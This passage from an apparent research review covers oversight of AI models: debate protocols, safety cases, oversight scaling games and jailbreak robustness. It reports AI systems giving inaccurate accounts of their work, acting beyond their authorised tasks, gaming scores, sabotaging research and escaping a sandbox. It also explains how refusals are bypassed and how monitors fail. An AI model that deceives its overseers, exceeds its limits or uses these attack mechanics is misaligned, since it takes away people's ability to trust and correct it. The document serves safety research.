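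Prover-estimator debate tries to preserve this efficiency. A prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, assigns each one a probability of being true. Alice must then choose a subclaim where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins, so hiding a flaw no longer helps Alice. Bob can give all the subclaims low probabilities without knowing which one is false, and Alice cannot show that any particular probability is unreasonable.

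Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover in this game wins against any dishonest estimator if she can break the problem into solvable parts in a stable way. They also prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using computing effort comparable to hers. The proof constructs the estimator's strategy after the prover has committed to hers, so the estimator must be able to adapt to the prover.

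Stability means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must not greatly change the probability of the conclusion. Suppose an argument needs 100 independent subclaims to all be true. If each has a probability of 99.9 percent, the conclusion has a probability of about 90 percent, but if each has a probability of 99 percent, it drops to about 37 percent. Few human judges could tell a 99.9 percent probability from a 99 percent one. The protocol rejects unstable arguments like this even when they are correct, which makes it less useful but does not let false claims through. The main theorem of an earlier preprint contained an error related to stability, which three of the present six authors found and fixed by changing the definition.

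The finished theorem still falls well short of a worst-case guarantee. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a protocol as successful if training leads the model to answer correctly on *almost all* questions drawn from a distribution $\mu$. This limits how often the model fails on questions from $\mu$, but an attacker writes his own prompts. The theorem also concerns only whether answers are correct, and a jailbroken model may correctly answer a question that its policy forbids. To use debate against jailbreaks, a developer would have to make the models argue about whether a reply breaks the policy, and the debate would have to end in a small question with a clear answer. The dispute over whether a hacker had jailbroken Fable 5 suggests that the answer will sometimes be unclear.

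Experiments on debate lag behind the theory. Buhl and colleagues report some evidence that debate makes judges more accurate when the debaters have information that the judge lacks, but so far this benefit has not carried over to settings with little or no information gap. Most of the experiments also used the same reading-comprehension dataset and shallow debates, so they barely test the recursion that the theorems depend on.

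### A safety case built on debate

Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, ask what a developer could argue if debate training worked. They imagine an agent that does AI research inside the company that built it, and consider the danger that it sabotages this research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a datacentre with no outside connection, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The argument needs four premises.

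1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, meaning that neither debater could do much better with a different policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
3. During deployment, the share of mistakes does not drift above a slightly higher limit $\varepsilon$.
4. A system with error rate $\varepsilon$ cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

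The first premise fails if a model deliberately avoids a winning strategy so that training never reinforces it, which researchers call exploration hacking. For instance, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning it. The developer needs evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards in this way. Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to look for such evidence but concede that nobody knows how to make it robust, which they call a major gap.

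The second premise requires a proof that debate approximates a full examination of every argument and counterargument. It also requires such an examination to reach the truth. Random mistakes by human judges should average out over many rounds, but a bias that the judges share is rewarded every time. The premise also requires stability, for which Buhl and colleagues provide no evidence.

For the third premise, the developer continues training during deployment. Models debate every answer and action, and the developer retrains the system at short intervals with the same reward as before. The final paper gets a stricter check, in which a version of the model trained as a checker debates it several times. The developer uses the paper only if it passes every time.

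The fourth premise depends on how many bad actions it takes to do serious harm. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions in one run and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, so it makes about two errors per run. The chance of sabotage in a run is below one in a trillion if sabotage takes 20 bad actions, but about 86 percent if it takes only one. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a scheming model could coordinate its errors. Buhl and colleagues therefore treat every error as if the worst possible adversary had chosen it, and they rely on the resets to keep errors from adding up between runs.

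Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone could make this argument convincingly with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes the field more broadly, arguing that alignment safety cases mostly justify a system after development, whereas safety-critical industries use safety cases to manage hazards over a system's whole life. This criticism only partly applies to Buhl and colleagues' case, because its third premise covers the period after release. But their case includes no hostile users. The agent's developers ask the questions, and they monitor those questions to prevent misuse. The case therefore cannot show that a public chat assistant would withstand jailbreaks, even if all four premises held.

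### Low and high stakes

The safety case tolerates some errors because it covers only a low-stakes setting, a term Paul Christiano defined in 2021. A setting is low-stakes if a few decisions can do only a little damage, so only average behaviour matters. In a high-stakes setting, a few bad actions could do severe harm.

More precisely, let $\rho$ be the most value that a single bad decision can lose, and let $k$ be the number of decisions the system makes before its developer retrains it. The setting is low-stakes if $\rho k$ is small compared with everything at stake. Given a perfect training objective, continued training can then keep the total loss over $T$ decisions, compared with an aligned system, to roughly

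$$\rho k \sqrt{T}$$

up to a constant factor. With $k = 100$, this comes to $100{,}000\rho$ over a million decisions, or $0.1\rho$ per decision. Over a hundred million decisions, it comes to $1{,}000{,}000\rho$, or only $0.01\rho$ per decision. The average loss shrinks towards zero, but the permitted total keeps growing. A developer who can live with the total has a useful guarantee, but nothing in the bound says that the failures will stop.

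Real objectives are imperfect. If debate training leaves an error rate of $\varepsilon'$, Buhl and colleagues suggest adding a second term:

$$\rho k \sqrt{T} + \rho\,\varepsilon' T$$

Dividing the new term by $T$ leaves $\rho\varepsilon'$ per decision, however long training continues. The bound therefore does not guarantee an average loss below the level set by the overseers' mistakes. That level falls only if the oversight improves or each mistake causes less loss.

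### When the overseer is weaker than the model

It is an empirical question how often overseers make mistakes when they are weaker than the model they supervise. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied it with four games. In each, a model playing the guard tries to see through or stop an opponent.

They measured skill with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the guard has rating $E_G$ and the opponent $E_H$, the guard's chance of winning is

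$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

The researchers gave each model two ratings per game, one as guard and one as opponent, based on matches between many pairs of models. Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in eleven. The researchers then fitted lines relating these ratings to the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which model answered better. They used the lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points above the guard in general ability.

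| Game | What the guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out, through discussion and votes, which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden malfunction that the opponent has put into a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

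A judge who tossed a coin would score 50 percent in debate, so debate's large lead over the other three figures is less impressive than it looks. All four estimates already include the benefit of intermediate steps, in which a trusted model vets a slightly stronger one, which then vets the next. Every step has to succeed, so three steps with a 90 percent chance each give a 73 percent chance overall. The estimates are generally even lower for wider gaps in ability.

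More encouragingly, guards gained more from general ability than opponents did in Mafia, Debate and Wargames. Opponents gained more only in Backdoor Code, where stronger models became better at producing working backdoors but not at hiding them. A developer may therefore be able to choose forms of oversight that favour the overseer.

These percentages are extrapolations from simple games. Engels and colleagues told models to deceive rather than training them to, and the calculation assumes that each step of oversight is independent of the others. Role-playing an escape is also very different from escaping. The models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now several generations old, so the method is more useful today than the numbers. But the Elo formula gives a chance below 100 percent for any pair of ratings, so the method can estimate how often oversight will fail but can't guarantee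 that it won't.

### Repairing ten known failures

Oversight is easier when a test for the failure already exists. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten such failures to repair: sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for what the user wants) and concealing uncertainty.

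For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote the code. After a monitor had approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks without showing the agents any test questions, and the agents shared their scores and tried again. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

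$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}$$

If a model behaves well on 60 percent of the test questions before training and on 90 percent afterwards, the method has closed 0.75 of the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which drops to zero if the model fails to improve on any benchmark. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

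For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never worked on. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also appeared in nearly all the tests with Petri, an auditing tool that simulates conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. When the agents worked with only one benchmark, however, the improvement did not generalise. This fits the earlier point about missing inputs, since a model learns from a test only about the cases it contains, even if the scoring is perfect.

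Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each, for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and because picking the best of roughly 150 attempts makes the agents' result look better than it is.

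A failure that has been mitigated can still occur. Removing it, even just on the benchmarks, would require a score of 1. In tests of which parts of their system mattered, Chen and colleagues report that the complete system closed 23.3 percent of the gap for sycophancy in one comparison and 29.4 percent in another, so most of the gap remained. These were single runs, and the results for other failures differ, but they show that a large improvement can still leave many failures.

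The experiment closest to the hopes for scalable oversight used a weaker model to improve a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on a general capability index (158 against 156). After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version reached 65 percent on the Petri audit, using about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72 percent. The 65 percent score is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet 5 had been improving its results on this same kind of audit, and the capability gap between the two models was tiny. Neither version of Opus 4.8 got a perfect score.

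Ready-made tests also protected the experiment from a problem that *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes. Much alignment research involves fuzzy tasks that people find hard to check, so automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving the developer confident in an unsafe model. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such work, and that their agents have no score to improve when a failure is new or rare and no benchmark exists.

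The automated researchers needed supervision too. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a better score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Training against one failure can make another worse, so Chen and colleagues had Sonnet 5 work on all ten failures together and discarded any method that significantly worsened one of them. OpenAI ran into this kind of trade-off in September 2026 with an update to its leading model.

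OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The company planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it shelved the release on 28 September. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in GPT-6 Astra, including inaccurate accounts of what the model had done. The model also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

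Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had become less "lazy" on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Training could link the two, because rewarding an agent for finishing hard tasks can also reward it for continuing when it should have stopped to ask.

The episode is evidence for oversight, because the tests caught the problem before the public could use the model. It also suggests that good tests don't make failures easy to train away. OpenAI had the tests, and presumably a strong incentive to make the model pass them by October, yet the update still did worse than its predecessor on some of the behaviours they measured.

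The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did not settle the matter either. OpenAI released it in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety documentation, which reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests but a greater tendency to leave known obstacles out of reports. OpenAI also saw regressions in jailbreak resistance and adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good results on such tests harder to interpret.

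### Correcting failures after release

Optimists can reply that the developer can keep overseeing a model during deployment and correct failures as they appear, so the model does not have to be perfect at release. The third premise of the debate safety case works this way. It addresses the problem of missing training inputs, because each new kind of prompt becomes training material once someone has used it. Such loss bounds come from online learning theory, and many of them hold even if an opponent chooses the inputs. Nobody has proved such a bound for a large language model, but the idea suits jailbreaks well, since an attacker's new prompt succeeds for a while before the developer trains against it.

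This works only if somebody notices the failure and the correction arrives before much harm accumulates. The correction must also not bring back old failures, which is a real risk given the history of GPT-6.1 and 6.2. The school's tutor meets these conditions easily. If a pupil finds a way to get answers on Monday and the developer fixes it by Friday, a few exercises have lost their value. The research agent might meet them too, if sabotage really takes many bad actions and the debates catch most of them.

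Responding quickly matters more when the system acts by itself. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to work offline. According to Mint, monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. That was quick by human standards, but a capable agent can take many actions in that time, all of which count towards $k$ in Christiano's terms.

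Some failures are too harmful to accept even once. If a jailbreak gets a model to produce a working attack on a hospital's computer system, retraining the model the next day does not undo the attack. With $\rho$ that large, $\rho k$ is large even if the developer retrains after every decision. Engels and colleagues also point out that if each round of oversight carries a fixed risk of permanent loss of control, the chance of having avoided it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. At a risk of 1 percent per round, it falls to one half after 69 rounds.

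Buhl and colleagues accept that their third and fourth premises both fail in high-stakes settings, where the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably operate. They describe three ways the approach might still work, but are far from confident in any of them. A developer could check proposed actions before the system carries them out, so that a mistake results only in a rejected proposal. With methods for finding situations in which a model behaves badly, the developer might be able to train on them in advance. Human judges may also overlook mainly minor errors, in which case the remaining failures would be mostly harmless. Checking in advance has a particular weakness against attackers. Three independent checks that each miss one bad action in a hundred would together miss one in a million, but checks by copies of the same model are not independent, and a prompt that deceives one copy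 may well deceive all three.

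## Why trained refusals fail on unfamiliar prompts, and what adversarial training removes

Better oversight does not add the prompts that were missing from training. A modern chat assistant usually refuses a direct request for forbidden help, but it may comply when the same request is put in another form.

### Two causes of failed refusals

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

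Objectives compete because a developer trains one model to do several things at once: to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse forbidden requests. These goals usually agree, but a prompt can set them against each other. The conflict is visible in the objective OpenAI used for InstructGPT, an earlier model whose training method it carried over to GPT-4. In simplified form, training maximises

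$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0) \;+\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\log \pi_\theta(z)]$$

Here $r$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and this term teaches refusals. The second term penalises the model $\pi_\theta$ for moving away from its earlier version $\pi_0$, and the third rewards it for predicting ordinary text $z$. Both pull the model back towards its old behaviour of continuing whatever it received. The trained model is therefore a compromise, and on some prompts the last two terms count so strongly against refusing that they outweigh the first.

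Mismatched generalisation arises because refusal training uses far fewer examples than pretraining. Pretraining covers an enormous variety of text, so the model learns to understand many languages and formats. When a request it should refuse comes in a form that only pretraining covered, the model understands and answers it because it never learned to refuse requests in that form.

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas by using them to design attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. They used 32 forbidden requests adapted from the developers' own safety tests. When asked directly, GPT-4 complied with 3 percent and Claude with none. But for every request, at least one attack got an answer from each model. On 317 further requests, which the researchers had not seen while designing the attacks, the three best attacks together succeeded 96 percent of the time against GPT-4 and 99 percent against Claude.

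In control tests, they changed one attack so that it no longer set the model's goals against each other, and its success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22 to 6 percent. The same kind of change to another attack cut its success rate from 25 percent to zero. These results support the idea of competing objectives, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers could not inspect how either company had trained its model. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports newer experimental support for mismatched generalisation.

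The results for Claude also show the limits of training against specific attacks. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude against one popular family of jailbreaks, and every attack in that family failed. Claude even refused a harmless request written in the same style. But other attacks still worked for all 32 requests.

Both models are long obsolete. Leading models now resist most of the fixed tricks that worked in 2023, and attackers who adapt to a model's replies cause most of the remaining failures. The two causes still help explain why training on more examples reduces failures but may not eliminate them.

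### A wrong rule or limited robustness

Wei and colleagues describe gaps in training. A more worrying interpretation is that the model never learned the rule its developer meant to teach. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, an online essay, argues for this using clear-cut cases such as requests for a nerve agent recipe. A model trained on much of the internet can recognise that people disapprove of such help. No rater would have marked a recipe as good during training, and the companies have strong commercial reasons to prevent one, yet jailbreaks kept working. The essay concludes that models learned narrow substitutes for the rule, which produce refusals on prompts like those in training and fail elsewhere. This is the goal misgeneralisation that Buhl and colleagues describe.

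The essay argues against "alignment by default", the view that capable models will easily pick up human values because their training text is full of them. On that view, a rule against helping with obvious, serious harm should be among the easiest to learn.

One reader of the essay pointed out that some jailbreaks tell the model a false story in which helping would be right. A model that believes the story may have good values but be gullible. Another reader objected that many jailbreaks contain no such story. The first reader also argued that a language model can play many characters, so a jailbreak may replace the helpful assistant with another character and leave the assistant's values unchanged. The essay's defender answered that users need the whole system to be safe, whichever character is speaking.

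According to the same discussion, a carefully tuned jailbreak often works much less well once somebody paraphrases it. If that is right, part of its effect comes from incidental details of its wording, which is better explained by the model having limited robustness than by it having the wrong aims.

The two interpretations differ most in what they predict when nobody is attacking. A gullible model should behave well among honest users, while a model with the wrong aims could still misbehave whenever its situation differs enough from training. The existence of jailbreaks is not enough to tell which interpretation is right, because both predict them. Solving jailbreaks would not settle the question either. According to the essay, it would be weak evidence for alignment by default, but succeeding after years of trial and error is different from finding the problem easy.

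The "purple" experiment from 2024 shows that limited robustness alone can produce this pattern. Kim and colleagues trained models never to write the word "purple", a rule so simple that they could label every training response without error. Training on 2,841 questions raised the rate at which the models avoided the word from between 11 and 15 percent to 100 percent, but under the first attack it fell to 3.5 percent or less. A larger training set didn't solve the problem. Bad values are an implausible explanation, since there is nothing wrong with writing "purple". Larger models may still have learned the wrong aims, but their jailbreaks alone don't prove it.

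### Refusals that depend on one internal feature

Researchers can look inside open models to see why refusals are so fragile. A model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers called activations. Some patterns in these numbers, called directions, correspond to concepts, and some of them lead the model to refuse. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that four open models relied so heavily on one such direction that they largely stopped refusing without it. Other directions also carried information about refusal, but they did not make up for its loss. Six quite different jailbreaks all weakened this same direction, by up to 83 percent.

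Coalson and Hong call this design fail-open, like a lock that opens in a power cut. To make refusals fail closed, like a lock that stays shut, they train a model as follows.

1. Find the direction the model currently relies on to refuse.
2. Switch off that direction, and any found in earlier rounds, while the model reads harmful prompts.
3. Train the model to refuse those prompts anyway, which forces it to develop another way of refusing.
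4. In the same training, keep its answers to harmless prompts close to those of the original model, with nothing switched off.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

Steps 3 and 4 minimise the loss $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}}$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on the harmless prompts. Coalson and Hong found that equal weights ($\lambda = 1$) worked best.

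Across five models, the average attack success rate fell to 1.6 percent, a cut of 90 to 97 percent from the original models. The trained models complied with 88.5 percent of harmless prompts on average, more than models trained with other methods of similar strength. Over-refusal is hard to avoid. Another training method in the comparison cut attack success on a small Llama 2 model from 14.2 to 2.2 percent, but it also cut compliance with harmless requests that look harmful from 72 to 30 percent.

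The name "fail-closed" is slightly too strong for this method. The model has several ways to refuse, any one of which is enough, but it still answers if an attack suppresses them all. A system that truly failed closed would answer only when it had positive evidence that a request was allowed, and it would probably refuse many more harmless requests.

A developer's instructions can make the same attack more or less effective. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied system prompts, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. They prepared attacks against seven open models in their default state, then ran the same attacks after adding one of five short personality descriptions, none of which concerned safety.

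Changing the system prompt raised one attack's success rate on Llama 2 7B from 2 to 58 percent and lowered another's on Llama 3.1 8B from 54 percent to as low as 2 percent. In another test, 15 role descriptions of the kind users share online changed a starting success rate of 14 percent by between −10 and +50 percentage points. Harmful requests without an attack failed every time, whatever the system prompt.

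For 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality description gave the attacker a higher success rate than the default did. Chance alone would produce about 17.5 such cases, because if all six states were interchangeable, the default would have the highest success rate about one time in six. The size of the changes is more informative than the count. No personality was safe or unsafe in general. The one that raised a model's failure rate from 2 to 58 percent under one attack added only 4 points for the same model under a second attack and nothing under a third.

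Park and colleagues therefore treat attack success as a function of the model, the attack and the model's state. If the developer of the school's tutor adds an instruction to sound cheerful, she can no longer rely on last month's test. All seven models are small and date from 2023 or 2024. Attack success may vary much less in hosted models with newer robustness training, but a developer has to check this with her own system prompts.

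### The adversarial training loop

Adversarial training deals with missing inputs by having attackers supply them. The basic loop has five steps.

1. Train the model on ordinary examples.
2. Let people or programs search for inputs on which it fails.
3. Check that each one is a real failure and label it with the correct behaviour.
4. Add these cases to the training data and retrain, keeping enough ordinary examples for the model to remain useful.
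5. Measure how hard it is to find new failures, then go back to step 2.

Ideally, training would find the weights $\theta$ that minimise the worst loss $\ell$ over all allowed inputs $X$:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{x \in X} \; \ell(\theta, x)$$

In practice, no one can search all of $X$. The developer uses the set $A$ of attacks found so far and minimises the average loss on it:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} \ell(\theta, x)$$

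A low value of the second expression gives no direct information about inputs outside $A$. Adversarial training works to the extent that fixing failures on the attacks in $A$ also fixes failures on similar attacks.

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tested this method on a simple task. One model continued short stories, and a second model, the classifier, had to block any continuation in which a character got hurt. The researchers trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled passages. In three rounds, they then added 1,492 failures that contractors wrote by hand, 12,514 machine paraphrases of such failures, and 4,904 that contractors found with a tool that suggested which words to change.

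Contractors took 13 minutes on average to find a failure in the original classifier with the tool and 20 minutes without it. They took 26 minutes with the tool and 44 without it to find one in the final classifier. The remaining failures also seemed milder, with injuries more often implied than described. Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier versions, which suggests that training had removed old weaknesses without creating many new ones.

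An ordinary test would not have shown this progress. About 100,000 new passages included 2,447 that contained an injury, and every version of the classifier missed two or three of those. The original and final versions both missed two, even though the final version took twice as long to break.

The classifier also blocked about a quarter of harmless passages. This barely reduced story quality, because the first model could write another continuation. An assistant that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be far less acceptable.

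Redwood Research, which ran the project, had hoped for a system that, as far as it could tell, never produced an injury, but contractors could still find a failure in under half an hour. The classifier had only 304 million parameters, and Ziegler and colleagues thought that many of its errors came from not understanding the text. They expected larger models to do much better but to remain in "qualitatively the same situation". When the researchers themselves attacked the models, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had.

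### Training against an automated attacker

Human attackers are slow and expensive, so developers have started to train models to find attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that searched for ways to hijack the company's browser agent so that OpenAI could fix the vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports a much larger effort, which used about as much computing power as some of the company's largest reinforcement learning runs.

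GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which an attacker and a varied group of defending models train at the same time. The attacker earns a reward for causing a real failure, while the defenders earn one for resisting the attack and completing their original task, so they cannot earn it by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new methods. This training also addresses competing objectives, because the defenders practise on cases where following instructions conflicts with staying safe.

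GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of prompt injection test scenarios that differed from its training, while human testers succeeded in 13 percent. It also took control of a working vending machine agent in OpenAI's office, cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which OpenAI defines to include users' attempts to override the developer's instructions. The company says its tests found no loss of ordinary capabilities.

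The 0.05 percent figure measures Sol against the attacker whose methods it had trained on. An early version of GPT-Red discovered another class of attack that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95 percent of the time, and OpenAI puts its success rate on Sol only at "below 10%". SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks spread over several exchanges and limited in attacks hidden in images. Training against it will therefore give a model few good examples of either.

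### How GPT-6 Astra did in OpenAI's tests

A fairer test uses attackers that played no part in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports several such tests on the company's leading model, which OpenAI also trained against automated attackers. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests itself, without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect the deployed model. The results therefore measure what training achieved, and the complete product should be harder to break.

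The static test is a fixed set of attack prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Half came from what OpenAI calls a held-out attacker, meaning one it had not used to generate training data. OpenAI reports high refusal rates for Astra throughout. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak evaluations, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so its failure rate was about a fifth of Sol's.

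This comparison may overstate Astra's gain over earlier GPT models. The attackers in the static test were told to break those earlier models, so the models were bound to score badly. The cyber figures probably come from the same kind of prompts, and if they do, some of the gain arises because the attacks weren't written for Astra. Astra would probably score lower against attacks developed for it.

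The multiturn test partly addresses this concern. Its attackers can respond to what Astra writes and change their approach over several exchanges. They were also held out of training, and OpenAI describes them as quite different from the attackers it trained against. For an attacker budget of $n$ attempts, Astra passes only if all $n$ attempts fail to get unsafe help, so the test becomes stricter as $n$ grows. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models and calls this "promising evidence of robustness generalization". That seems fair, since the improvement extended to attacks outside the training set $A$, as adversarial training needs it to. But even the held-out attackers came from the same company and cannot represent every approach outsiders will try.

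Astra improved most on indirect prompt injection, where the attack sits in a web page or other outside material. Its failure rate on these attacks fell from 3.77 to 0.21 percent. Against attempts to override higher-priority instructions, its failure rate was 0.01 percent. These rates are averages over single attempts by OpenAI's own automated attackers. In an outside test by the firm Gray Swan that allowed 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5 percent.

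### Whether more capable models are harder to break

Astra is both more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and harder to jailbreak, which raises the hope that greater capability makes models more robust. A more capable model should be better at recognising a disguised forbidden request. If so, developers could expect fewer failures as models improve, even without working specifically on robustness.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK's AI Security Institute, Xander Davies (2025) reported that many people once expected more capable models to be more robust, but that the evidence did not yet support this. In data from an attack competition that the Institute ran with Gray Swan, models with higher scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, tended to be only slightly more robust. The summary published with the talk gives an $R^2$ of 0.097 (a correlation of about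 0.31), so GPQA scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness between models. Davies called GPQA a flawed measure of capability.

Davies's team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The model is equally intelligent in both cases, so the gap almost certainly reflects where its developer had invested. The team also took ten minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. Davies attributes gains of this size to targeted work such as classifiers and robustness training. These times depend on all the safeguards around a model, so they don't show how much training contributed.

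Greater capability can also create new weaknesses. In 2023 experiments by Wei and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo could not interpret some unusual inputs, so it could not comply with them. GPT-4 could interpret the same inputs and sometimes answered them. Wei and colleagues concluded that scaling alone would not help, because refusal training has to cover each new skill a model gains. They argued that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

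Giving a model time to reason before it answers might help more than making it larger. OpenAI says that its models learn to think through its policies before they respond, and that this makes them better at resisting attempts to bypass safety rules. This is plausible because a model that first works out what the user is asking for is more likely to notice that the answer is forbidden. But Astra's results can't confirm it, because its robustness training changed too. A clean test would be to vary how long one model can reason and attack it equally hard each time.

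Newer evidence mostly supports Davies. OpenAI credits Astra's gains to new robustness training, and it had trained every production model since GPT-5.3 against increasingly strong automated attackers. GPT-6.2 Astra also lost some jailbreak resistance, which shows that robustness does not rise automatically with each release.

More capable models also help attackers. GPT-Red far outperformed human testers, and although OpenAI keeps it private, others can build attackers from the models they have. Davies said that whenever defenders made progress, his team found more sophisticated attacks, and that the field was "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries. He said this seven months before OpenAI published its work on GPT-Red, and leading models have probably become harder to break since then. But GPT-Red could break almost every model OpenAI tested it on until the company trained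 a new one against it, and a stronger attacker may break Astra too.

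## What filters and monitors add, and what they cost

Filters and monitors can catch attacks that a model's trained refusals miss, but they use extra computing power and sometimes block innocent users. Theorems on filtering suggest that no filter can judge every text correctly. A developer therefore needs to know how often each layer misses an attack, and how much more computing power and mistaken blocking it would take to miss fewer.

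### One request, layer by layer

Suppose the school's mathematics tutor has a full set of safeguards, and a pupil sends it an exercise.

A prompt check can block an explicit request for the answer before the tutor responds. But it has to predict the tutor's response from the message alone, so it will pass an innocent-looking message that leads the tutor to give the answer away.

An activation probe works while the tutor reads and writes. It turns the tutor's activations into a probability that the exchange is forbidden:

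$$p = \sigma(w^\top \psi + b)$$

Here $\psi$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training, and $\sigma$ maps the result into the range from 0 to 1. The probe adds almost no computation because the model computes its activations anyway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on one of Google's open Gemma models needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

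Probes are less reliable on inputs unlike their training data. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes trained on short texts did not generalise to very long ones. Training on long texts helped, but getting similar results that way cost more than ten times as much. A probe also depends on one model's activations, so a developer who replaces the model has to train a new probe.

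An output check reads the reply as the tutor writes it and can stop it mid-sentence. It can catch a forbidden reply whatever prompt produced it, but it may miss one whose meaning depends on the prompt. For example, the number 14 reveals the answer only if the exercise was 6 + 8, and a check that reads only the reply can't detect that. The check also has to act early, because the system can't take back text that the pupil has already read.

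Account review covers many conversations together, so it can catch a user who assembles an answer from harmless pieces. It is weak against someone who attacks only once or uses many accounts, and it often catches misuse only after it has happened. Insurance Journal (2025) reported in August that Anthropic had detected misuse of its models, banned the accounts involved and tightened its filters. OpenAI has since given its monitors more context on users it considers high-risk, so that they can catch misuse spread over several conversations.

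When account review or an outside report reveals a way around the filters, the developer fixes them, and the same method should then fail for the next pupil who tries it.

### Training a filter from written rules

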